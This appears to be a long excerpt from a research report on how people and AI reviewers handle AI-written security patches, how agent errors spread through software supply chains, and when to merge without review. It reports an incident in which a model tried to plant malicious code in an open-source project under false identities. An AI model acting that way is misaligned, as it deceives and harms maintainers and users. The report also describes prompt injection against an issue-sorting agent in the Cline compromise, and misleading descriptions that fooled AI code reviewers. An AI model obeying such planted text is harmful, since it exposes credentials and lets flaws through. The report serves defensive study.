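No published experiment seems to have measured how many bad AI-written security patches people approve when reviewing a mix of good and bad ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias among the open research questions about reviewing AI-written code. Existing experiments cover related tasks.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) have planned the experiment closest to security patching. They want 60 freelance developers to fix real Python flaws, sometimes alone and sometimes with a language model. They will then use hidden tests to find "fake fixes", which pass the tests the developer can see but leave the flaw in place. So far they have reported only a pilot with eight PhD students and an old model, GPT-4o-mini. The students produced two fake fixes in 16 attempts without the model and none in 16 with it, the opposite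 of what the researchers expected. The difference could easily be chance with numbers this small. Even the full experiment will not test how well people judge a finished fix, because the participants write the fixes themselves.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested code review with 29 professional developers, who worked on their own, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that the researchers had written to cover every major problem and had ChatGPT rephrase. The developers kept 89% of the model's points on average. They saved no time, because they had to check those points, and they felt no more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises the study as showing that reviewers with the model's help found more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

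GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably point out more of the serious problems. But GPT-4 also drew reviewers' attention to the code it commented on, and a better model could do this just as strongly. The description of a patch may have the same effect. If the agent writes that the flaw is in the decoder, the maintainer will look at the decoder, where the wrong patch for the image library looks most convincing.

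Khojah and colleagues found some evidence against automation bias. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as written by a language model. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer for complex code. Their eye movements were about the same length in labelled and unlabelled parts, which the researchers took to mean that they read the labelled parts no more thoroughly. An earlier study had found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time may help.

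Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found. They also supplied no tests, so participants could not rely on a passing result, as a maintainer reviewing an agent's patch can. Participants who know a camera is tracking their eyes may also take more care than usual.

Two further studies looked at whether developers notice security problems. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw at once that an AI-written function let any user edit anyone else's profile, and the other found a problem by asking the AI whether it had missed anything. The other 12 did not check for security or were satisfied with code that was still vulnerable. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44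 professional developers wrote security code with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess its security. None produced a fully secure program either way, and many did not realise this.

These results probably understate how well maintainers review patches. Someone reviewing a security patch knows there is a flaw, and usually knows the code far better than a participant who has just opened it. The second study also suggests that much of the problem is a lack of security knowledge, which would affect the review of a person's patch as much as an agent's.

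Experts can catch many bad patches when they look for them. Reviewers who examined patches for AIxCC's planted flaws rejected more than a third of those that had passed the automatic checks, and the two reviewers who worked with Iranmanesh and colleagues rejected 26 of 92 patches from one model. But these reviewers were doing research, with the flaw already identified and good reason to expect mistakes. The results don't show how many bad patches a careful reader misses, or how often a busy maintainer reads that carefully.

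### How agents' pull requests fare

GitHub records show how reviewers behave outside experiments. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to popular projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They compared the 1,293 that concerned security with 634 security changes by people in the same projects.

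| Pull requests | Share merged | Median time until closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, all security changes | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, vulnerability fixes only | 53.9% | 3.4 hours |
| Agents, other changes | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| People, security changes | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| People, other changes | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

Maintainers rejected agents' security changes nearly twice as often as people's. They also wrote more than twice as many comments on agents' security changes as on agents' other changes. So, on average, reviewers do scrutinize agents' security work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI-written code in general goes through more rounds of review than code written by people.

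The average combines short and long requests, which projects handled very differently. Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a rough measure of a change's size. Projects merged 53% of the security changes with descriptions longer than 69 words and took a median of 16.5 hours to close them. They merged 86% of those with shorter descriptions and closed them within minutes, about the same as for changes unrelated to security. OpenAI's Codex wrote especially short descriptions, with a median of 37 words for vulnerability fixes. Projects merged 84% of those fixes and closed them in a median of under six minutes.

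Six minutes is hardly enough to build a large C project and replay a crash, let alone look for a second route to the flaw. But the developer who ran the agent may have done this before opening the request, and some of the fixes must have been too simple to need it. Nobody later tested whether the merged fixes worked. Reviewers spent the least time on small, briefly described changes like the image library's patch.

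How often a person reads the code at all is harder to establish. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI agents were the only reviewers for another 23%, and the remaining 16% had some recorded human participation.

Agents' pull requests get about as little human attention as people's own. In projects that had both kinds, a person took part in the review of 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The content of the comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's requests. Another 9% of the comments on agents' requests and 5% on people's dealt with automated tools such as continuous integration. The rest count as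 human review, a category that includes a bare "looks good to me".

These percentages depend heavily on the definition of review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses only the more popular projects in the same collection and classes 9,799 of 11,048 agent pull requests as reviewed by people. Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 requests across the full collection, so the two studies must be counting different things. Maintainers can also read every line and merge without commenting, or comment without reading the code, and neither study can detect these cases.

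### When the reviewer is a model

AI agents already review many of these changes without human help. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review vulnerable code they had written identified 78.7% of the vulnerabilities. Six standard security tools together missed 97.8% of the flaws that the researchers had proved mathematically. A separate review step is therefore worth having even when the same model does the review, although it still misses about one flaw in five.

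Models also tend to overrate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote patches for ordinary software issues and then rated patches for correctness from 0 to 10. They rated their own patches higher than identical patches attributed to another model. This resembles a developer asking an agent to check its change before merging. Starting the reviewer in a fresh conversation removes the most obvious sign of who wrote the patch, but may not remove the whole effect. Mierczuk and colleagues did this and still found that Claude and GPT-5.5 differed systematically in how they graded their own patches, though that alone doesn't show that either was lenient.

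A description of the code can also sway a model. Alexopoulos and colleagues showed six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities, first with neutral instructions and then with a statement that the code was free of that kind of flaw. All six reported fewer vulnerabilities after reading the statement. GPT-4o-mini reported them in 97% of the files at first and 4% afterward, while Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, went from 96% to 89%.

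The high scores under neutral instructions are less impressive than they look, because Opus 4.5 also reported a vulnerability in 88% of the files that developers had already fixed. Some of those reports may have been about other, real flaws. The researchers also read its explanations for the vulnerable files and found that 46% described something other than the known flaw. A model that flags nearly everything can't tell a fixed program from a broken one, which a reviewer of security patches has to do. Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested two automated review tools on copies of real projects, where a hostile contributor's misleading descriptions got 32 of 33 known flaws accepted back into the code.

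Developers may not act on an AI reviewer's warning even when it is correct. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers changed the code after 60% of valid comments by people, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools, depending on the tool. Comments about a specific block of code led to changes more often than general comments on the whole pull request. Developers have some reason to skip AI comments, since many are wrong or irrelevant, but maintainers who rely on an AI reviewer can't assume that anyone acts on what it finds.

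### Changes to the review process

Researchers have measured parts of four possible improvements, though seldom with security patches and seldom by counting the bad ones that get through.

#### Evidence from running the code

In its advice to 1Password, Anthropic favoured checking patches by running them, and developers like this kind of evidence. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) reports a survey in which 80% agreed that additional material such as test cases would increase their trust in automatic patches, though more trust is only an improvement if the patch is correct.

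*AI Watchdog* (2026) offers a better argument for it, summarising five experiments with 731 participants on how people use AI advice. Explanations made people less likely to accept bad advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem themselves. Unlike a paragraph about the decoder, a transparent picture makes the patch easier to check, because the maintainer can open it with the patched library and see the damage immediately.

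The evidence shown to reviewers matters because a patch can block the original attack and still fail against another, as often happened in the runs by Iranmanesh and colleagues. A reviewer who saw only that the original attack was blocked would have had misleading evidence that the patch worked. Showing which other inputs the agent tried, including ones the program should accept, and what the program did with them would be more useful. Nobody has yet measured how many more bad patches reviewers catch with this information.

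#### Hiding the explanation at first

A reviewer could also look at the flaw and the changed lines and write down where the cause seems to be before reading the agent's account. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they accept an answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions with AI advice. Forcing functions reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, while explanations did not reduce it.

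The experiment did not involve software. Experienced reviewers might also learn to type something meaningless to get past the extra step. *AI Watchdog* cites a less encouraging study, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

Developers may not want the delay either. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried two versions of an AI review tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One presented its review immediately, and the other answered developers' questions. Developers generally preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The researchers did not count missed faults, so the less popular version may still have been safer.

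The evidence for hiding descriptions is much stronger for AI reviewers. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions from the malicious pull requests, the review tools again detected the flaw in every case where the description had misled them. Hiding the description takes almost no effort, and a project can still give it to a second reviewer, who needs it to judge whether the change does what its author intended.

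#### Independent reviewers

A second reviewer helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 20% of bad patches, 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and 20% when they miss the same patches. Using a different model for the review avoids a model's tendency to favour its own work, but the two models may still have the same training data, bug report and gaps in knowledge.

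1Password's study illustrates the limits of using two models. Its graders came from different makers but used the same answer key, and as flyingpenguin pointed out, they missed most of the Linux patches that repeated a mistake in that key. A reviewer who worked out independently what the code should do would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake. On an open-source project, that reviewer is usually a maintainer, since few other people know the code well enough.

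Projects also need to know who the second reviewer is. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a security challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and vouched for it under false identities, but a human maintainer refused the code. Support from an unfamiliar account should therefore count for very little, however knowledgeable it sounds.

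#### Limits on volume

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on volume. It studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

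Code quality did not visibly suffer, as developers reversed or repaired merged changes no more often than before. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or the earlier human reviews had caught less than people assumed. This result is more reassuring for ordinary features than for security fixes, because users seldom notice a partly fixed security flaw.

A project can also limit the size of each patch. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared patches by developers and by Llama 3.3, an older model, for more than 20,000 software issues. The model introduced 185 new vulnerabilities, compared with 20 for the developers. Patches that touched more files or contained more new code were more likely to introduce a vulnerability. Large patches may be riskier only because they address harder problems, in which case a limit would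 make the agent split the work or give up without making the work any safer. A size limit also wouldn't change the patch for the image library, which is already as small as a patch can be.

Limiting the number of patches should give maintainers more time for each one, but He and colleagues observed only what happened as the load rose. Nobody has tested whether reviewers who get fewer patches read them more carefully or just finish earlier.

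## How one agent's error or capture spreads to many users

When a reviewer misses a bad patch, the damage depends on how many people run it. Most programs include components written by other people, and code reaches users through a software supply chain of shared components, build systems and registries. Problems with an agent can spread through this chain in three ways. A wrong patch in a shared library reaches every program that includes the library. A model that serves many projects can make the same mistake in all of them. And an attacker who takes control of an agent with access to a project's publishing systems may be able to release software in the project's name, however good the agent's patches are.

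### A wrong patch in a shared library

Suppose 1,000 programs include the image library, 200 directly and 800 through another component. In one year, an agent writes six patches for the library that each stop a reported crash, and the project merges them all without review. If a third of the patches are wrong, as the maintainers' tests suggested for the newest model in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, two are bad. The table compares the library with a program that has the same patches but that no other program includes.

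| | Stand-alone program | Image library |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches in a year | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong patches in a year | 2 | 2 |
| Programs that receive each patch | 1 | 1,000 |
| Correct fixes delivered | 4 | 4,000 |
| Wrong fixes delivered | 2 | 2,000 |

When many programs share the patched code, the benefit of correct fixes and the harm of wrong ones grow equally, so correct fixes still outnumber wrong ones by two to one. But checking becomes far more valuable. If a maintainer spends 12 hours a year reading the six patches and catches one of the two wrong ones, this spares one program a bad patch if only that program uses the code, and 1,000 programs if they all share it. Auto-merge might therefore be reasonable for a company's internal tool but reckless for a popular library.

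The figure of 2,000 is an upper estimate. Some patches that fail a maintainer's test are sound, and many programs never use the part of a library that a patch changes. For example, a program that only opens ordinary photographs is unaffected if a patch makes its image library damage transparent images. Programs also install library updates at different speeds. If 300 of the 1,000 programs update automatically, those 300 have the bad patch within a day, while the other 700 still have the original overflow.

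If a patch leaves one route to the flaw open, these programs are no easier to attack than before, but the advisory lists the new version as fixed, so teams that update close their alerts and stop looking. People's mistakes already spread this way, as with the two popular npm packages that Afonso and colleagues found still vulnerable. A patch that adds a new flaw is worse because it also harms users whom the old flaw was unlikely to affect.

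### The same mistake in many projects

Projects that share no code can still use the same agent, as many OSS-Fuzz projects now do with CodeMender. If the agent misunderstands one kind of flaw, it may mishandle that flaw in every project that uses it.

Shared mistakes make very bad outcomes more likely, even though they don't change the average number of bad patches. Suppose an agent fixes the same kind of flaw in 100 projects and has a 10% chance of error in each. If the errors are unrelated, about ten patches will be wrong, and the chance of more than 20 is below one in a thousand. If the errors coincide completely, there is a 90% chance that every patch is right and a 10% chance that all 100 are wrong. The average is still ten, but when all the patches are wrong, an attacker who works out the mistake in one project can use it against the other 99.

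No published study seems to have counted how often a remediation agent repeats a wrong fix across projects. There is some evidence about different agents working on the same flaw, such as the many agents that trusted the wrong packet length in Wireshark. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models, all now old, on 56 flaws and found only two that exactly one model could fix. The models mostly fixed the same easy flaws. This doesn't show that their wrong patches were alike, because two models can fail on a hard flaw for different reasons.

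#### Do models fail on the same inputs?

The best measurements come from ordinary code. In N-version programming, an old method for making software more reliable, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs, but Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that versions by separate human teams often failed on the same ones. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also happens with programs written by twelve language models, using 224 programming-contest problems.

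They compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If there are *T* tests and the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of them, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁*F*₂ / *T*. With ten tests, a program that fails four and another that fails five should share two failures. The researchers divided the difference between the actual and expected counts by its standard deviation, so a score of zero means the failures are unrelated. If the programs in this example shared four failures, they would score about 2.4.

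The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Part of the difference arises because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the score rises with the number of tests. Strong overlap on edge cases is still a concern for security patches, because vulnerabilities tend to occur in those cases.

With voting, a majority of five programs was fully correct 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a single program. This was 44% of the improvement that voting would have brought if the programs' failures had been unrelated. The share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Even the best pair of models, at 97%, did slightly worse than the best model alone, at 98%.

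Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic mistake, so failures that look different can have a common cause. Some mistakes came mainly from particular models. On another problem, four of the twelve models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time in the same way. This is the closest evidence that a model would repeat the same kinds of mistakes from project to project.

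Several limitations weaken these results. Most of the models were small or old, and they were tested on contest problems rather than security patches. Some tests are also harder than others, so even unrelated programs would fail the hard ones together, which raises the scores.

It isn't clear whether better models will have more varied failures. In the contest problems, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite trend on general multiple-choice questions: when two models were both wrong, accurate models were more likely to pick the same wrong answer. The two studies measured different things, and neither tested repair agents.

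A project that has only one model can still vary the information it gives that model. *ExploreRepair* (2026) had three agents, all using the same model, investigate the same 169 vulnerabilities with different kinds of evidence, such as a map of the code or an account of what the code was meant to do. The best agent fixed 59.8% of the vulnerabilities, while the three agents' combined fixes covered 72.2%. Running any one agent three times would probably have produced some of this gain. The rest suggests that an agent's mistakes depend partly on the information it is given.

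A shared agent also has an advantage over many separate developers. If its makers discover a habitual mistake, they can correct the agent once and recheck every patch it has written, provided they kept a record of each one.

### The Cline compromise

The agent that sorted issues for the coding tool Cline wrote no patches, but it was still dangerous. Cline began using it on its GitHub project on December 21, 2025. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. It could read the project's code but not change it. However, its workflow shared a store of temporary files with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions, and anyone who took control of the agent could use that connection to get the release credentials available to the publishing workflow.

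The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the weakness in late December and reported it privately to Cline on January 1. Khan's *Clinejection* lists three further attempts to reach the company, the last on February 7. Khan published the finding on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. By then the weakness had existed for 50 days, including 39 days after Khan first reported it.

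Somebody else had probably found it by then. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's nightly publishing runs between January 31 and February 3. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a store for editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and found no unauthorised releases.

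Cline was wrong about the credentials. It had replaced the ones for the extension stores, but on npm it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear there.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, and revoked the right token. The security company StepSecurity estimated that people had downloaded the bad version roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's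 *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

The advisory rates the incident's severity as low, which is fair for what the package did, but the access that made it possible was much more serious. Cline's editor extensions had about five million installations, and Khan points out that the nightly credentials could also publish the main version in both extension stores. If Cline had failed to replace those credentials too, an attacker could have sent malware to everyone whose editor updates automatically.

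#### How much was the agent to blame?

Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way for the attacker to get the token, but can't rule out another. Ordinary human failures also caused much of the damage. A prompt answer to the January report would have closed the weakness weeks earlier, and deleting the right token would have prevented the February release.

The case still matters for remediation agents because they also read strangers' reports and run commands. An agent in the same position could have exposed the same credentials even if every patch it wrote had been perfect. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a valid npm token could publish without that approval.

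Cline has since stopped using shared temporary files in its release workflows. It now publishes to npm through GitHub Actions using OpenID Connect, which lets the registry verify the publishing workflow without a long-lived token that someone could steal. It also promised Khan that it would handle security reports promptly.

### Similar attacks without AI

Attackers can get the same kind of access even where a project has no agent. On September 1, 2026, someone posted 77 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to public GitHub projects in 43 minutes, and six more in the next two minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report on the campaign, which the security company Radware uncovered. The posts went to 61 projects, including the security scanner Trivy and part of the package manager Homebrew. They came from 74 accounts,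 many probably stolen, but Radware suspects one person was responsible.

Radware found the campaign while studying prompt injection, but these posts targeted project workflows, not an AI. They worked only where a workflow inserted outsiders' text directly into its own commands, a mistake programmers have long known how to avoid. Radware confirmed that the attacker's command ran in two cases but couldn't determine whether the attacker had changed any code.

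Two out of 61 is a poor success rate, but the attempts take almost no effort. In a larger campaign in November, attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 projects, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. The campaign affected at least 1,835 projects, again about 3%. In March, Robinson's *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026) also warned of an autonomous campaign that scanned public projects for insecure workflows and stole their credentials. Removing the AI agent from a badly configured workflow would therefore leave much of the danger.

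#### XZ Utils

The best-known attack of this kind relied on human trust. Its target was XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. One volunteer had done most of the work on it for years. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the volunteer to share control, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that could give the attackers control of some Linux machines through their remote-login service.

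Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor at the end of March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

As far as anyone knows, no model took part in this. Review did not prevent it because the attacker had gained the authority to approve changes. An agent whose patches a project has merged for years would have earned similar trust, and anyone who took over its account would inherit that trust without spending two years earning it.

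### What limits the spread

The main safeguards act after a change is merged and before it reaches users, so they cover errors and attacks by people as well as agents. Each has a weakness when the release is a security patch.

#### Staged release

In a staged release, a new version goes to a few users before everyone else. If the image library's patch first went to 10 of the 1,000 programs and their users complained about damaged pictures, the other 990 would never receive it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step and sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows machines had already crashed, and many needed repair by hand.

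Cline later moved its extension's users, 11 million by Cline's count, gradually to a rebuilt version. Maintainers of an open-source library usually have less control over a rollout, because anyone can download a new version from the registry immediately. Linux distributions partly make up for this by trying new versions in their test releases, which is why the XZ backdoor never reached most servers.

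Installing a patch in ten of 1,000 programs first won't show that it leaves open a second route to the flaw, because those ten programs will seem to work. Publishing the patch also reveals the flaw to attackers while the other 990 programs are still unpatched.

#### Builds with recorded origin

A project can attach a signed provenance record to each package, linking the package to its source code and the automated build that produced it. StepSecurity found that Cline's legitimate releases had these records but version 2.3.0 did not. Another warning sign was that someone had published that version manually from a user account. StepSecurity flagged the package 14 minutes after it appeared.

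npm accepted the package without a provenance record, and people kept installing it for almost eight hours. Provenance can block a release only if the registry or the customer refuses packages that lack it.

Provenance has limits even when somebody enforces it. In the XZ case, part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code, so a build from that source would not have included that part. A dishonest maintainer could have added it to the source instead, at a greater risk of discovery. A wrong patch that a project merges by mistake still gets a valid record, because provenance shows where code came from, not whether it is correct.

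#### Version pinning

Pinning a dependency means using one exact version of it until a developer decides to change it. When Khan published the weakness on February 9, Khan advised users to pin Cline to a known good version and turn off automatic updates. Anyone still following this advice eight days later avoided the bad release.

Pinning also keeps out good patches. As a compromise, a team can wait a few days before accepting any new version, which would have been long enough to avoid Cline 2.3.0. Most teams would want to exempt urgent security fixes, but the image library would publish its wrong patch as a security fix, so that patch would be exempt too.

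#### Rollback

Withdrawing a bad version stops new installations but doesn't undo what earlier ones did. Cline's clean release did not remove OpenClaw from users' machines, and the advisory told them to check for it and uninstall it themselves.

Rolling back a security patch also restores the original flaw, which attackers may have studied by now. If the image library withdrew its wrong patch, transparent pictures would work again, but attackers could also exploit the original flaw again. Switching off the optional block until a correct patch is ready is safer. Users would lose transparent pictures for a while, but the block could no longer cause an overflow in the decoder or the thumbnail function.

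### One correct fix for everyone

A patch to the image library affects every program that uses it, which makes a good patch very valuable as well as a bad one dangerous. Without a fix in the library, each of the 1,000 programs would need its own, and many would never get one. If an agent wrote all 1,000 fixes separately with the same one-third error rate, about 333 would be wrong, and finding them would take 1,000 reviews. A single patch to the library has the same chance of being wrong, but one maintainer can check it for everyone.

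The agent's work and the maintainer's time are therefore most valuable in widely used libraries, where OSS-Fuzz finds many of the flaws it reports. Safeguards against a bad release can also do harm there. Holding the image library's patch back from 990 programs for a day protects them if the patch is wrong, but leaves them open to attack for another day if it is right.

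## Weighing delay against wrong patches

Whether that extra day is worthwhile depends on a few quantities that a project can at least guess at. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) studied a similar problem, when system administrators should install a vendor's patch. Their rule is to install it as soon as the expected loss from a break-in reaches the expected loss from a faulty patch. Faulty security patches were common long before language models wrote any. In the paper's sample of 112 patches for vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001, vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 (18%), and three of the 19 replacements were also faulty.

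For half of the 20 bad patches, the first warning came within 17.5 days, so an administrator could wait to install a patch while other people found its faults. A project deciding whether to merge an agent's patch can't rely on other users in this way, because nobody is running the patch yet. It has to compare the harm from delaying the patch for review with the harm a reviewer would prevent.

### A rule for merging without review

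By a simple version of that comparison, a project should merge at once if

*s* × *h* × *d* × *L* > (*w* − *w*′) × *H*

The left side is the expected loss from waiting:

- *s* is the chance that the patch fixes the flaw. Holding back a patch that doesn't work costs nothing.
- *h* is the chance, on any one day, that an attacker exploits the flaw.
- *d* is the number of days that review adds.
- *L* is the loss if an attacker succeeds.

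The right side is the expected harm that review prevents. The chance of merging a harmful patch is *w* without review and *w*′ with it. *H* is the harm such a patch does, including the damage from a flaw that the team wrongly marks as closed.

A day of waiting counts towards *d* only if it makes the patch reach users later. If a project releases new versions on Fridays, a patch that waits from Monday to Wednesday for a reviewer still reaches users that Friday, so *d* is zero.

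Multiplying the daily rate *h* by the days of delay *d* gives a good estimate of the risk only for short delays. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) instead models the risk from delay as 1 − e^(−λt), which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 100%. At a daily rate of 5%, this formula gives 14% over three days, close to the 15% from multiplication. Over 30 days it gives 78%, while multiplication gives an impossible 150%.

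### Two invented cases

In the first case, attackers are already exploiting a flaw in software on a company's internet-facing server. In the second, a payments library has a flaw that attackers can reach only when an unusual setting is turned on, and nobody is known to have tried. All the numbers are made up. The agent and the reviewer are equally good in both cases, so the answers differ only because of the other inputs. The table also gives the value at which each input, changed alone, would reverse the answer.

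| Input | Server under attack | Answer reverses | Payments library | Answer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 70% | Below 20% | 70% | Never |
| *h* | 5% a day | Below 1.4% | 0.02% a day | Above 2.6% |
| *d* | 3 days | Below 21 hours | 5 days | Above 643 days |
| *L* | $2 million | Below $571,000 | $1 million | Above $129 million |
| *w* − *w*′ | 30% − 15% | Never | 30% − 15% | Below 0.12 points |
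| *H* | $400,000 | Above $1.4 million | $600,000 | Below $4,700 |
| **Expected loss from waiting** | $210,000 | | $700 | |
| **Expected harm prevented** | $60,000 | | $90,000 | |
| **Answer** | Merge at once | | Wait for review | |

For the server, waiting three days for review costs $210,000, more than the $120,000 of harm that even a reviewer who caught every harmful patch would prevent. Review is worth the delay only if it takes less than about 21 hours. A company that keeps a qualified engineer on call can therefore have its patches reviewed even during an attack, but a volunteer project usually can't promise a review that quickly.

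A change in *H* alone can also reverse the answer for the server, and *H* is easy to underestimate. Suppose the typical harmful patch closes one of two routes to the flaw, attackers find the other just as easily, and the team takes 30 days to notice. The chance of a successful attack in that time is 78%, so *H* is about $1.55 million, and the company should wait for the reviewer.

For the payments library, *h* is the only input likely to change enough to make waiting for review the wrong choice. It would have to rise about 130-fold, which could happen if attackers started using the flaw. Otherwise, even a careless reviewer is worth waiting for, because review only has to stop about one in 860 harmful patches.

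Beattie and colleagues could not measure the chance of a break-in, so they suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, the ages at which the discovery of bad patches slowed. Either delay would be far too long for the server. A project still has to guess *h* before it knows who is attacking.

#### How often patches are that urgent

US federal deadlines give a rough idea of how many flaws resemble the one on the server. In June, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a directive that ties each deadline to four facts: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other flaws can wait longer,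 some until the next major upgrade. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to start meeting these deadlines.

At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to the email-security company Paubox. These deadlines are for installing existing patches, not merging new ones, and one agency may not be typical. Still, a project that skipped review for every security fix would mostly be skipping it for flaws more like the one in the payments library than the one in the server.

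Paubox also reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve known exploited flaws in 2025. For an organisation that slow, cutting three days of review would remove only a small part of the delay.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the flaw stays fully exposed during review, but the team can often block the attack some other way while someone reads the patch. If a firewall rule stopped four in five attacks on the server, *h* would fall from 5% to 1%, and the company should wait. Similarly, an agency that takes a system off the internet can get a different deadline under the CISA directive, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

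Beattie and colleagues left out the option of switching the service off, because they thought a site that could do without the service probably shouldn't be running it at all. That seems too strict, since a company may manage without a feature for a day even if it needs it the rest of the year.

Rollback lowers *H*, but only for faults that somebody notices. If payments start failing, the company can return to the old version within the hour. Suppose this cuts *H* for the payments library to $20,000. Review would then prevent $3,000 of expected harm and cost $700 in delay. The rule ignores the cost of the reviewer's time, but if that were more than $2,300, merging at once would now be cheaper.

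A team can also merge first and review the next day. On the server, this avoids the three days of exposure, and the reviewer may find the second route before 30 days pass. It is probably the best choice when an attack is under way and no reviewer is awake. It only works if someone does the review, which is easy to postpone once the alert is closed.

#### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can change some of the inputs. A public fix raises *h* for everyone who hasn't yet installed it, and a false report can raise *w*.

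Attackers can also exploit the rule. If a project skips review whenever a flaw is under attack, an attacker can avoid review just by reporting that a flaw is being exploited. The agent should therefore never judge urgency from the report it is acting on. The company's own logs and CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws are harder to fake.

#### Losses outside the company

A company that estimates *L* and *H* will probably count only its own losses. If a break-in on the server cost customers another $3 million, the expected loss from waiting would rise to $525,000. If a bad patch to the payments library stopped thousands of shops from taking payments, *H* would rise instead. Including other people's losses can therefore favour either patching sooner or waiting. The maintainer of a free library bears almost none of either loss and may not know who would bear them.

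### How much autonomy each kind of patch can bear

Nobody can estimate seven inputs for every patch, so a project can set rules for each kind of patch based on how people would discover a bad one and how much damage it could do before then.

| Kind of change | How a bad patch comes to light | Normal rule | While attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
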